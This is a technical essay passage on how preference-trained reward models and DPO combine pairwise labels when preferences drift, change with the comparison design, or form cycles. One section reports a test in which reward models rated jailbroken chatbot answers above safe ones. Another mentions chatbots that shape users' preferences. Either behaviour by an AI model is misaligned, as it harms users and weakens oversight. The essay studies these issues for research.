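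| Option | Utility, first period | Utility, second period | Mean utility | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 58.5% | 0.94 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 65.3% | 1.13 |
| C | −3 | 1 | −1 | 26.2% | 0 |

A wins 53.6% of its comparisons with B and 63.3% of those with C. It has the highest mean utility and is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each rival head to head. The fit still puts B first, because B wins 84.2% of its comparisons with C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the same point with three hidden contexts of unequal size. In their example, the best option wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival but comes second.

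Borda's rule rewards options that do reasonably well against all the others. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues found an example in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The answer that came first in the Borda order was only the second or third choice of each group. Similarly, a fixed model fitted to data from several periods could favour an answer that was not the most popular in any of them.

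Some developers change the voting rule unintentionally. According to Halpern and colleagues, many replace the labels for each pair with the majority choice before they fit the model. The fit then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. A small penalty on large scores keeps the fit finite when one option wins every contest. In the table, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the ranking matches the order of mean utility. The two orders always match for two equal periods if each majority vote draws equally on both. In practice, though, a company is likely to collect all its votes on a pair at about the same time.

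### What undated comparisons cannot recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of mean utilities from comparisons that lack the hidden context, even with unlimited labels. Their proof uses two options, A and B, and two equally common contexts. We can treat the contexts as periods. In one history, people prefer B by 3 and later prefer A by 1. In the other, they prefer B by 1 and later prefer A by 3. Mean utility is higher for B in the first history and for A in the second.

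In this setting, people always choose the option they prefer, however small the difference. Both histories therefore produce an even split. Any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one.

If people chose according to the Bradley-Terry model instead, B would win 61% of the comparisons in the first history and 39% in the second. The option with the higher mean utility would win the majority in each history, as the result for equal periods requires. The randomness in people's choices reflects how strong their preferences are. A company that takes a majority vote among many labelers within each period removes most of that randomness and so returns to the setting of the proof.

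Random choice does not solve the general problem, because an analyst without dates does not know how many periods there were or how many labels came from each. In the earlier example, people preferred A by 4 for 40% of the labels and B by 2 for the rest. A had the higher mean utility, but a constant preference for B of 0.14 would produce the same win rate.

Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to every continuous model of choice. One of their proofs dilutes strong preferences with indifference:

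| Preference for A | Share of labels | Preference in the remaining labels | Mean difference | A's pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none remain | 1 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 10% | indifferent | 1 | 55.0% |
| 100 | 1% | indifferent | 1 | 50.5% |

The mean difference stays at 1 while the labels approach an even split. An equally diluted preference for B would approach the same split from the other side, so no fixed number of labels can reliably distinguish the two.

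### A test with mixed instructions

The first experiment in the 2023 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was twice its number in one of two equally common contexts and zero in the other, so its mean utility still equalled its number. An option just below 0.8 had a Borda score of about 90% and one just above had about 45%, although their mean utilities were almost the same. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda scores.

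The second experiment used Anthropic's published comparisons of chatbot answers. Half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful, and half which was less harmful. The team trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe answer and one jailbroken answer.

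| Training labels | Jailbroken answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

We can treat the two instructions as preference states with equal shares. The combined model's result fell between theirs, near the midpoint of 28%. The experiment shows that labels collected under one instruction can weaken what a model learns from labels collected under another. It is weak evidence for the Borda reading, since many other ways of combining the labels would also give an intermediate result. The labels also differed by instruction rather than by period, so nobody's preferences had to change.

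The team also had to hide the context. In the original data, most helpfulness prompts were harmless, while most harmlessness prompts aimed to provoke bad behaviour. A model could therefore infer from the prompt which instruction applied and learn to follow both. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. Prompts may also partly reveal drift in real data. If the company's users ask about exams in spring and holidays in autumn, a neural network can learn different preferences for the two kinds of prompt without seeing a date.

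### Past selves as voters

The voting analogy has a weakness. An electoral law gives people votes for reasons its supporters can defend, but the company's preference states get one vote for each label the company bought. If it collected 1,500 labels in spring and 500 in autumn, the spring state would have three times as many votes, perhaps only because the budget was larger in spring. Reweighting can correct the shares, but the company still needs a reason for the weights it chooses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar criticism of direct preference optimization, which removes the separate reward model without supplying "a theory of whose preferences count".

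Philosophers disagree about whether past selves should have a vote. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose values the person has to combine. Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician and now wants to study physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and she owes her university place partly to them, so it is reasonable for her to give their wishes some weight.

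This argument supports giving past preferences some weight, but not setting that weight by the number of labels. For Pettigrew, the relevant considerations include what earlier selves sacrificed and how closely they are connected to the present self, and rationality does not require equal weights. In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, Pettigrew compares the present self to the head of a university department, who may favour their own projects somewhat but must also consider their colleagues'.

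Pettigrew also considers using the Borda count to combine the preferences of different selves. A standard objection is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, a risk that Siththaranjan and colleagues raise for annotators. This matters little for past selves, whose choices are already on record. Pettigrew still prefers a weighted average of utilities when the strength of preferences is known, because the number of options ranked between two others is a poor guide to how much better one is than the other. By this argument, a company with dated labels should fit each period separately and average the results. It would have to assume that a unit of utility means the same in spring and autumn, which is doubtful if labelers became hastier.

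Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that combining a person's preferences across time also differs from combining votes because an AI system can change those preferences. If the company's own chatbot accustomed people to brief answers over the summer, the company helped to produce the autumn votes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding which preferences an AI system should serve, and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious. One standard resembles unanimity, because it requires the system's behaviour to rate at least as highly as inaction under every preference state the person could reach. In some of their examples, only inaction meets this standard. The unanimity guarantee for fitted scores is much weaker, because it covers only pairs on which the periods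 agree.

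## The estimate as a product of how comparisons were collected

The fitted scores depend not only on what people preferred but also on which answers the company showed side by side, and when. A sceptic could therefore deny that they summarize anyone's preferences. David Freedman made the general argument in his 2006 paper *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”*, which is mainly about outcomes that take only two values, as comparison labels do. If a model is nearly right, the ordinary standard errors are nearly right, and the sandwich formula adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the formula may correct the standard error, but the parameter itself is probably meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics".

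In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the formula in the way that worried Freedman. They acknowledge that votes may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they report sandwich intervals, citing Huber and White for the result that the estimates are still approximately normal in large samples. They cite Freedman's paper only for its outline of the technical assumptions.

Freedman's exception applies to the company's original file. With two answers, the fitted model gives A a 60% win rate, which accurately describes the labels. The sceptic's objection is stronger with three or more answers, because the same preferences can then produce opposite rankings depending on how the comparisons were collected.

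### When the design changes the target

If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the design affects only how precise the estimates are. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves that the fitted scores converge to the true ones for a wide range of fixed designs, even as the number of options grows. The error bound for a pair depends on its effective resistance, a quantity from circuit theory. If each comparison is a wire, two options with many short routes between them have low resistance, and the data determine their score difference precisely. A company that rarely compares A with C learns their score difference slowly, mostly from comparing each with B, but its estimate still approaches the true difference.

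The rule about total wins shows why this fails when the model is wrong. If some set of scores matches every pooled percentage, there are no errors to balance, so the design doesn't affect the solution. Otherwise, the errors in each option's comparisons have to cancel, and the design determines how much each error counts.

An analyst can easily mistake this effect for a difference between people. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an industry in which women's and men's incomes rise with education along the same curve, but the two groups have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted to the two groups have different slopes, so the analyst concludes that education raises income more for one sex than for the other. Similarly, two companies whose users had the same preferences at every point in time could rank the same answers differently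 and conclude that their users have different tastes.

### A cycle from two consistent periods

Suppose the first period supplies 40% of the labels for every pair. The utilities of A, B and C are 6, 0 and −6 in the first period and −1.5, 0 and 1.5 in the second. Each period follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The last column gives the fit when people compare all three pairs equally often.

| Pair | First period | Second period | Pooled | Fitted |
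|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 99.8% | 18.2% | 50.8% | 47.9% |
| B over C | 99.8% | 18.2% | 50.8% | 47.9% |
| A over C | over 99.9% | 4.7% | 42.8% | 45.8% |

In the pooled labels, A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A with 57.2% of the votes. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as leads grow. In the first period, A's lead over C is twice its lead over B, but its win rate against C is barely higher. In the second period, C's lead over A is twice its lead over B, and its win rate is 95.3% against A, compared with 81.8% against B. The pooled majority therefore matches the second period's preference between A and C, but narrowly goes against it in the other two pairs.

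In voting theory, such a cycle usually requires at least three groups of voters. If people in this example always chose the answer they preferred, the answer preferred in the second period would win every comparison with 60% of the votes. Two groups are enough here because people choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how strongly they prefer one answer to the other.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so the fitted scores depend on how often each pair is compared. The mean utilities are 1.5 for A, 0 for B and −1.5 for C. When all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted scores rank them in the opposite order, C, B, A. The next table varies only how often people compare A with C.

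| A–C comparisons per 100 of each other pair | A's score minus B's, and B's minus C's | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.084 | C, B, A |
| 50 | −0.055 | C, B, A |
| 11.8 | 0 | three-way tie |
| 5 | 0.018 | A, B, C |
| 0 | 0.034 | A, B, C |

Every row has the same preferences and the same mix of periods within each pair. More labels would make the company more confident in whichever ranking its design produces.

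The fitted differences are small, and distinguishing a 50.8% majority from an even split would take about 13,000 labels on A and B. But these differences can still matter in training. With the training strength used earlier ($k=5$), the fit in the first row would make C 2.3 times as likely as A if both started equally likely.

### Designs that nobody chose

Companies often generate answers with a language model and compare random pairs of them, so they may never decide how often to compare A with C. Shirali and colleagues prove a version of the order theorem for this case, for direct preference optimization. If both answers in a pair are drawn independently from one pool, the fitted model ranks each answer by its chance of beating a random draw from that pool. In the cycle example, the ranking changes from C, B, A to A, B, C once B makes up more than about 81% of the pool, because A and C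 are then rarely compared.

Near-copies have the same effect. Suppose the pool contains one A, one C and several paraphrases of B, and people compare all pairs equally often. The fit still puts C first with eight paraphrases, but puts A first with nine. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce many versions of the same answer, and that the number of versions reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference. A company can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to identify.

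Shirali and colleagues give an example in which slightly changing one response's share of the pool changes which of the other two ranks first. If the example is read as two equally large periods, responses A, B and C have utilities of 6, 1 and 4 in one period and 3, 9 and 4 in the other. A and B are equally common in the pool. B ranks first when C makes up 2% of the pool, and A ranks first when C makes up 4%. Shirali and colleagues stress that the effect remains with unlimited data and full coverage of the responses.

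They found the same sensitivity in the Pew survey about electric vehicles. When they moved a fifth of the sampling probability from some survey answers to others, a different answer came first in the Borda order. The test used utilities from a model of the survey responses rather than data from a deployed system, so it shows only what could happen with realistic disagreement.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how far the top-ranked option's average utility can fall below the best option's. If both options in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool, the ratio of the best option's average utility to the top-ranked option's is at most the square of their two-option limit. For utilities between 0 and 4, this maximum ratio is 4.3. If the draws are linked, so that some options meet certain opponents unusually often, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. They raise this concern about Chatbot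 Arena, which samples new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### When pair and period coincide

In the cycle example, the labels for each pair come from both periods in the same proportions. The error can be worse when the labels for different pairs come from different periods. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 2 in the first period and −2, 1 and 0 in the second. The company compares A with B only in the first period and B with C only in the second.

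| Pair | First period | Second period | Labels collected | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 4.7% | first period only | 73.1% |
| B over C | 11.9% | 73.1% | second period only | 73.1% |
| A over C | 26.9% | 11.9% | none | 88.1% |

The fit puts A above B by 1 and B above C by 1, so it puts A above C by 2, even though people preferred C to A in both periods. A fit is guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences only if the design is balanced, and this one is far from balanced.

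The company cannot detect the mistake from the file. The fit matches both observed percentages exactly, so no KL divergence remains. Dates do not help either, because constant utilities of 2, 1 and 0 would have produced the same labels on the same dates. The company changed the pair and the period together, so it cannot separate their effects, a problem statisticians call confounding. The inference about A and C depends entirely on the false assumption that B was equally good relative to the others in both periods.

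Leaderboards create a partial version of this problem when they retire models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts 205 models that Chatbot Arena had in effect retired without announcement by cutting their sampling rates to almost zero. The paper also simulates 2,000 contests among four models as the mix of tasks shifts from one type to another. One model, for example, beats model D 90% of the time on the first type of task but only 20% of the time on the second. If D leaves halfway through, the final ranking differs from the one with all four models present throughout, including in the places of the remaining models.

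The ranking with all four models present also depends on how many contests the simulation assigned to each type of task, so the paper goes too far in calling it the true ranking. The comparison still shows that a decision about D's sampling can change the reported order of models whose abilities stayed the same.

### Direct preference optimization as a weighted projection

A wrong model can make the design matter even when preferences never change. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes its rewards from the language model's own probabilities. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some reward functions. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set it can express, $n_{ab}$ the number of comparisons between $a$ and $b$, and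 $p_{ab}$ the win probability under the true reward. With many labels, DPO finds

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{\{a,b\}} n_{ab}\,D\big(p_{ab}\,\|\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)\big).$$

Gopalan and colleagues call this a weighted KL projection of the true reward onto the set $\mathcal R$. If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, the minimum is zero and the counts have no effect on the result, provided the compared pairs connect all the responses. If $\mathcal R$ does not contain it, the counts determine which errors remain in the fit.

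Their example has three responses, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has one parameter, $\theta$, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Starting from equal probabilities, it can represent only rewards of $\alpha$ for X, $-\alpha$ for Y and 0 for Z. Z's reward is therefore always halfway between those of X and Y, so the true order (Y, X, Z) is impossible.

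| X–Z comparisons per comparison of each other pair | X | Y | Z | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | Y |
| 3.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 10 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | X |

When comparisons of X and Z dominate, the fit has to place X above Z, as people do. But in this model, raising X lowers Y by the same amount, so Y, the best response, falls to last place. The probability of Y drops below its starting value, and the model's average true reward is lower than before training. Drift, noise and poor training cannot be the cause, because each person's labels come from one fixed reward and the example assumes unlimited labels and exact optimization.

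This error arises because the policy class is restricted, meaning the language model can express only a limited set of behaviours. If each response had its own adjustable probability, DPO would recover rewards of 2, 3 and 1, up to a constant, under any connected design. In the cycle example, by contrast, each answer already has its own score, and a larger network would not help because no single set of constant scores can reproduce the pooled labels. A real project may have both errors. The projection then has the same form but uses pooled win rates instead of win rates from a single reward.

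Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to each response's reward, limited to changes that would leave the result of ordinary RLHF approximately the same. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a general preference dataset and tested it on a separate benchmark, RewardBench V2. AuxDPO raised accuracy by 32% relative to the untrained model, and standard DPO raised it by 14%. This supports their diagnosis of DPO, but their theory assumes that one true reward produced all the labels, so the correction has no such reward to recover when preferences have drifted.

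Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe the dependence on data differently. In their formula, a response's fitted reward is the logarithm of its frequency among chosen responses divided by its frequency among rejected ones. They present this as valid whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. However, their proof treats the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the two frequencies, the odds that $a$ beats $b$ are then

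$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)},$$

which is a Bradley-Terry model with worths $\pi_w/\pi_l$. The assumption rules out cycles, so the formula does not cover the cases in which the sceptic's charge is strongest.

### Declaring a target design

The usual reply to the sceptic is to declare a target design and reweight the labels to match it, as described earlier. Chatbot Arena does this for pairs. Chiang and colleagues sample some pairs more often than others to reduce uncertainty, but they want scores that reflect a uniform distribution over pairs, so they divide each vote's weight by the probability of sampling its pair.

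This removes the arbitrariness from the cycle example. If the company made five A–C comparisons for every 100 of each other pair, it would give each A–C label a weight of 20, and the fitted ranking would again be C, B, A. The scores would then be descriptive statistics of the kind Freedman allowed, because they summarize how people would have chosen in a survey with a stated design.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 labels for each of the common pairs and 50 for A and C, the reweighted fit puts C about 0.17 above A, with a standard error of 0.19. If the company had spread the same 2,050 labels evenly across the pairs, the standard error would have been about 0.06.

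Reweighting also leaves the ranking opposite to the one given by mean utility, and the company still has to justify its choice of target. Giving every pair equal weight isn't neutral, because nine paraphrases of B then have far more influence than one version would. A sensible declaration of the target would have to treat paraphrases as a single answer.

Nash learning from human feedback could avoid the choice of pair weights. It uses the win rates directly to find a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its guarantee on average utility does not depend on how often people compare each pair, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. For the cycle, it would produce B 81% of the time and A and C about 10% each. But the pooled win rates would still depend on how many labels came from each period, so the company would have to declare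 the period shares.

Weighting does not help when each pair was compared in only one period, because it cannot replace the missing comparisons from other periods. Chiang and colleagues' theory for estimating win rates has the same limit, because it requires every pair to have a positive chance of being selected throughout data collection.

### Randomizing pairs across periods

The company can prevent the confounding by choosing pairs at random from the same distribution in every period. If it had collected the same number of labels for each of the three pairs in both periods, the fit would have put C above B by 0.50 and B above A by 0.65. The fit would have predicted that C beats A 75.9% of the time, close to the pooled 80.6%, and its ranking would have matched the order of mean utilities.

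The company could also have corrected the order more cheaply by keeping the A–B and B–C comparisons as they were and adding an equal number of A–C comparisons, split between the periods. The fit would then have put C above A by 0.20, with B halfway between them. This still understates C's lead.

Randomization does not help in the cycle example, because every pair already has the same mix of periods. It is also impossible for answers that did not exist in the first period. For models that are still available, *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends the less strict approach of retiring them evenly across categories and keeping enough comparisons between old and new models to connect the whole leaderboard.

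### Reporting sensitivity to the design

A company that cannot change its data can at least report how much the scores depend on the design. Buja and colleagues generalize a test that White proposed for linear regression. The analyst fits the model twice, with different weights on the explanatory variables, and checks whether the two estimates differ by more than sampling error. For comparisons, the weights would apply to pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model is right for the pooled labels, both fits estimate the same scores.

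For the cycle, such a report would show A's lead over B changing from −0.084 to 0.034 as the weight on A–C comparisons falls from the same as the other pairs' to zero. The company would learn not to announce a winner without naming a design. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a related check, testing whether the Bradley-Terry scores predict held-out comparisons worse than each pair's own win percentage does. If they do, the paper treats the ranking as "a score-based projection of the retained comparisons" instead of a true order. A standard likelihood-ratio test would detect the model's misfit to the cycle about four times in five with roughly 2,200 labels spread evenly over the pairs.

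Analysts can estimate the effect of many changes to the votes without refitting the model each time. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses the slope of each vote's loss and the curvature of the total loss to calculate how that vote's weight affects the scores. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing five well-chosen votes or reversing three changed which model ranked first. Removing all the votes that involved an influential model could reorder much of the ranking.

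Two nearly tied models can change places when a few votes change, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, and random changes of the same size barely affected the overall ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed on average 13 times as many changes when they required the new order to be clear of the confidence intervals. To study how the estimate depends on the design, an analyst should reweight whole pairs, because the effect of reweighting does not disappear as votes accumulate.

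When each period's labels cover a different pair, a sensitivity report of this kind is misleading. The estimate stays at 2 for every choice of pair weights, so the ranking that is most wrong looks the most stable. Buja and colleagues warn that a constant estimate does not prove that a model is well-specified. A table of how many labels the company collected for each pair in each period would be more useful. Four of its six cells would be empty, including both cells for A and C.

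## The estimate as an outdated reading of current preferences

The company would not have to justify its period shares if only the latest preferences counted. It will release its chatbot to people who hold today's opinions, so it could treat the spring labels only as evidence about autumn preferences. The target is then the autumn score difference of −0.405. The pooled fit of 0.405 misses this by 0.81 and ranks the answers in the wrong order. More labels in the same proportions would not remove this error, so on this view the pooled fit is a biased estimate of current preferences.

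### How many new labels reverse the order

Suppose people used to prefer A, with a utility difference of $\Delta_{\text{old}}>0$, and now prefer B, with a difference of $\Delta_{\text{new}}<0$. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the pair's labels that date from after the change. The fit ranks B first once A's pooled win rate drops below one half:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\Delta_{\text{old}})+\lambda\,\sigma(\Delta_{\text{new}})<\tfrac12 .$$

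Solving for $\lambda$ gives the threshold

$$\lambda>\frac{\sigma(\Delta_{\text{old}})-\tfrac12}{\sigma(\Delta_{\text{old}})-\sigma(\Delta_{\text{new}})}.$$

If the difference goes from 3 to −1, A's old win rate was 45.3 percentage points above one half, and its new one is 23.1 points below. New labels must make up more than 45.3/(45.3 + 23.1) = 66% of the total, or about 1,960 for every 1,000 old ones. If the difference goes from 1 to −3, the two distances are swapped and the threshold is 34%, or about 510 new labels for every 1,000 old ones. In the company's case the threshold is 75%, as found earlier, because a mild preference replaced a firm one.

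Mean utility, weighted by period share, would change sign at 75% in the first reversal and at 25% in the second. The pooled fit therefore switches to the new preference sooner than mean utility does when the old preference was stronger, and later when it was weaker.

| Share of new labels | Fit, difference goes from 3 to −1 | Fit, difference goes from 1 to −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 0.24 |
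| 50% | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 75% | −0.24 | −1.28 |
| 90% | −0.68 | −2.03 |
| 100% | −1 | −3 |

As the share of new labels grows, a fit can get the order right long before it gets the size of the score difference right. With 90% new labels, both fits overstate A's current win rate by 6.8 percentage points. The resulting error in the score difference is 0.32 in the middle column and 0.97 in the last, where A now wins so rarely that a few wins from the old labels change the estimate a lot.

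The threshold applies to labels for this pair. If the file contains only these two answers and nobody compares them again after the change, the old order will remain no matter how long the company waits.

### A separate projection for each date

A dynamic Bradley-Terry model lets the scores vary with time. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, do not assume that the model is right on any date. They define the target at time $t$ as the closest Bradley-Terry model to that date's win probabilities, which in the notation used here is

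$$s^*(t)=\arg\min_s\sum_{\{a,b\}}D\big(p_t(a,b)\,\|\,\sigma(s_a-s_b)\big).$$

Each date has its own pseudo-true parameter, which weights every pair equally and does not depend on the number of labels from other dates. For the company, this parameter is 1.386 in spring and −0.405 in autumn. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses the same idea for long conversations in which the user's intention shifts. Its target at each turn is the parameter that minimizes the expected DPO loss under that turn's distribution.

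A single date rarely has enough comparisons to fit a model on its own. In American football, one of Bong and colleagues' applications, 32 teams play only 16 games in a round. Their method therefore also uses comparisons from nearby dates. To estimate the scores at time $t$, it gives each comparison a weight that falls with its distance in time from $t$, adds up the weighted wins for each pair, and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the totals. It repeats this for each date. If the weight follows a bell curve, which never reaches zero, an option that missed a round still gets a score for that round, provided the full set of comparisons allows a finite fit.

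The analyst has to choose the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall. Suppose the company's users had changed their minds gradually, so that A's win rate fell steadily from 80% to 40% over 20 weeks, with 100 labels a week. The simplest way to estimate the final 40% is to average only the most recent weeks.

| Weeks included | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
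|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.1 | 20.0 |

The best choice is to keep about two weeks of labels and discard 90% of the file. With ten times as many labels, the best window would be about one week and the typical error would fall by a little more than half, to 1.8 points. If preferences had been stable, the same increase would have cut the error to less than a third. Bong and colleagues prove bounds with the same pattern. In their bounds, the part of the error that depends on the amount of data is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of that amount, whereas a static model's error is inversely proportional to the square root.

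The estimate can converge faster for dates in the middle of the record. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, assume that scores change smoothly and show that the bias then grows only with the square of the bandwidth, because the biases from labels before and after the date have opposite signs and largely cancel. The latest date has no later labels to offset the earlier ones, so the preferences that matter most to the company are also the hardest to estimate.

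The comparison design still matters. Bong and colleagues' bound includes a term for how unevenly the options are compared with one another around the chosen date, and collecting more labels does not remove this term. The target weights all pairs equally, whereas the fit gives more weight to pairs with more labels. Reweighting the pairs would address this mismatch, as it does for a static fit.

Bong and colleagues simulated 50 options over 50 dates, with one comparison of each pair per date and win probabilities that changed smoothly without following a Bradley-Terry model. Their smoothed estimates placed options an average of 5.5 ranks from the correct position, compared with 10.7 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to each date separately. This result supports using data from nearby dates, but it does not measure the harm from pooling all dates. The theory also limits how fast win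 probabilities can change. Just after a sudden reversal, a smoothed estimate mixes old and new preferences much as the pooled fit does.

### Discounting as a change of period shares

A common shortcut is to fit one set of scores but give old labels less weight. Tian and colleagues trace exponential weights of this kind to a 2011 paper by McHale and Morton. Son and colleagues apply them to DPO. If $a_i$ is the answer that a person preferred to $a_i'$ at time $t_i$, and $T$ is the present, their loss is

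$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ln\sigma\big(r(a_i)-r(a_i')\big), \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The newest labels, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$.

With many labels, this loss has the same form as the undiscounted one, but with each period share $w_t$ replaced by

$$\tilde w_t=\frac{w_t\,\gamma^{\,T-t-1}}{\sum_k w_k\,\gamma^{\,T-k-1}}.$$

The discounted fit therefore converges to the scores closest in KL divergence to a reweighted mixture of past and present preferences. This pseudo-true parameter is closer to the current period's than the pooled one is, but it equals the current period's only if the old labels have no weight or the old preferences would have led to the same fit.

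The next table shows how far. It assumes 100 equally large time steps, a difference that goes from 3 to −1, and $\gamma=0.95$.

| Steps since the change | Share of new labels | Share after discounting | Ordinary fit | Discounted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 93% | 0.45 | −0.76 |
| 35 | 35% | 84% | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 20 | 20% | 65% | 1.49 | 0.05 |

Twenty steps after the change, the discounted fit still narrowly ranks A first, because 65% is just short of the 66% threshold. One more step of new labels would reverse the ranking. With a smaller $\gamma$, the fit would react faster but have less effective data to learn from. If preferences had never changed, discounting at 0.95 would make 100 steps of labels only about as informative as 39, and discounting at 0.9 would reduce that to 19.

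Son and colleagues derive $\gamma$ from the total amount of drift, which their theorem assumes the analyst can bound in advance. They evaluate the trained policy by its regret, the gap in expected current reward between it and the best available policy. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, their bound on regret falls with the fourth root of the number of labels. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual rate for stable rewards.

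### Tests with constructed drift

The most realistic opinions in the experiments by Son and colleagues come from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions on world affairs with the distribution of answers in each country. The researchers turned the answers into pairwise preferences and spread 10,000 of them over 100 time steps. Labels in the first third followed opinion in the United States, and labels in the last third followed opinion in a second country, which was Germany, Japan or Brazil. In the middle third, the probabilities moved gradually from the first country's to the second's. The researchers kept only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. They tested the trained models on new questions with the second country's preferences.

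Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, predicted more than 60% of the test preferences correctly after discounted training and about 55% after ordinary DPO. Much of the difference comes from how the two methods weight the data from each country. On that schedule, ordinary DPO gives the two countries roughly equal weight, while discounted training, with a discount of 0.95, gives the second country about 92% of the weight.

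They also tried adding the time step to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could in principle learn different preferences for different dates. This made no meaningful difference, possibly because the model was tested on step 101, which was not in its training data.

The gaps were larger when preferences reversed suddenly. In another experiment, one reward model labelled the early data and a different one labelled the rest, with the switch at step 51, 66 or 81. The two models disagreed on 50% to 100% of the training pairs, depending on the test. In the tests with sudden changes, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points when disagreement was common and the switch came late. The two methods did about equally well when the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and when preferences didn't change.

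These results show that discounting can work when the drift is large and its direction is consistent. They are weaker evidence on whether a company could choose the discount well. In a third set of experiments, on helpful and harmless answers, the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, which a company would not know. The exact value may not matter much, though, since accuracy in a small synthetic test stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97. Another limitation is that the drift in the survey data came from replacing Americans with Germans, Japanese or Brazilians, not from anyone changing their mind.

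A newer test uses ratings from real people but still imposes the change artificially. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They trained a small Bradley-Terry reward model on half of each person's data, then reversed some people's ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. For each prompt, the program had to pick one of four answers and received only that answer's rating. Average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

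| Share of people reversed | No further learning | Continued learning | PEARL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of the people had reversed their preferences, the frozen model did worse than choosing at random. An outdated model can be worse than no model because it recommends what people now dislike.

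PEARL tracks how certain the model is about each kind of answer for each person. If a prediction misses by more than that person's recent average, the method makes the model somewhat less certain about similar cases and leaves the rest unchanged. With half the people's ratings reversed, PEARL scored 0.641, while the best method that only dropped old observations scored 0.560. Forgetting everything at the same rate discards labels that are still correct. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that real people change only some of their tastes, such as their liking for detail but not for accuracy. But their main test completely reversed each affected person's ratings, so it is stronger evidence for remembering people who did not change than for remembering the unchanged tastes of someone who did.

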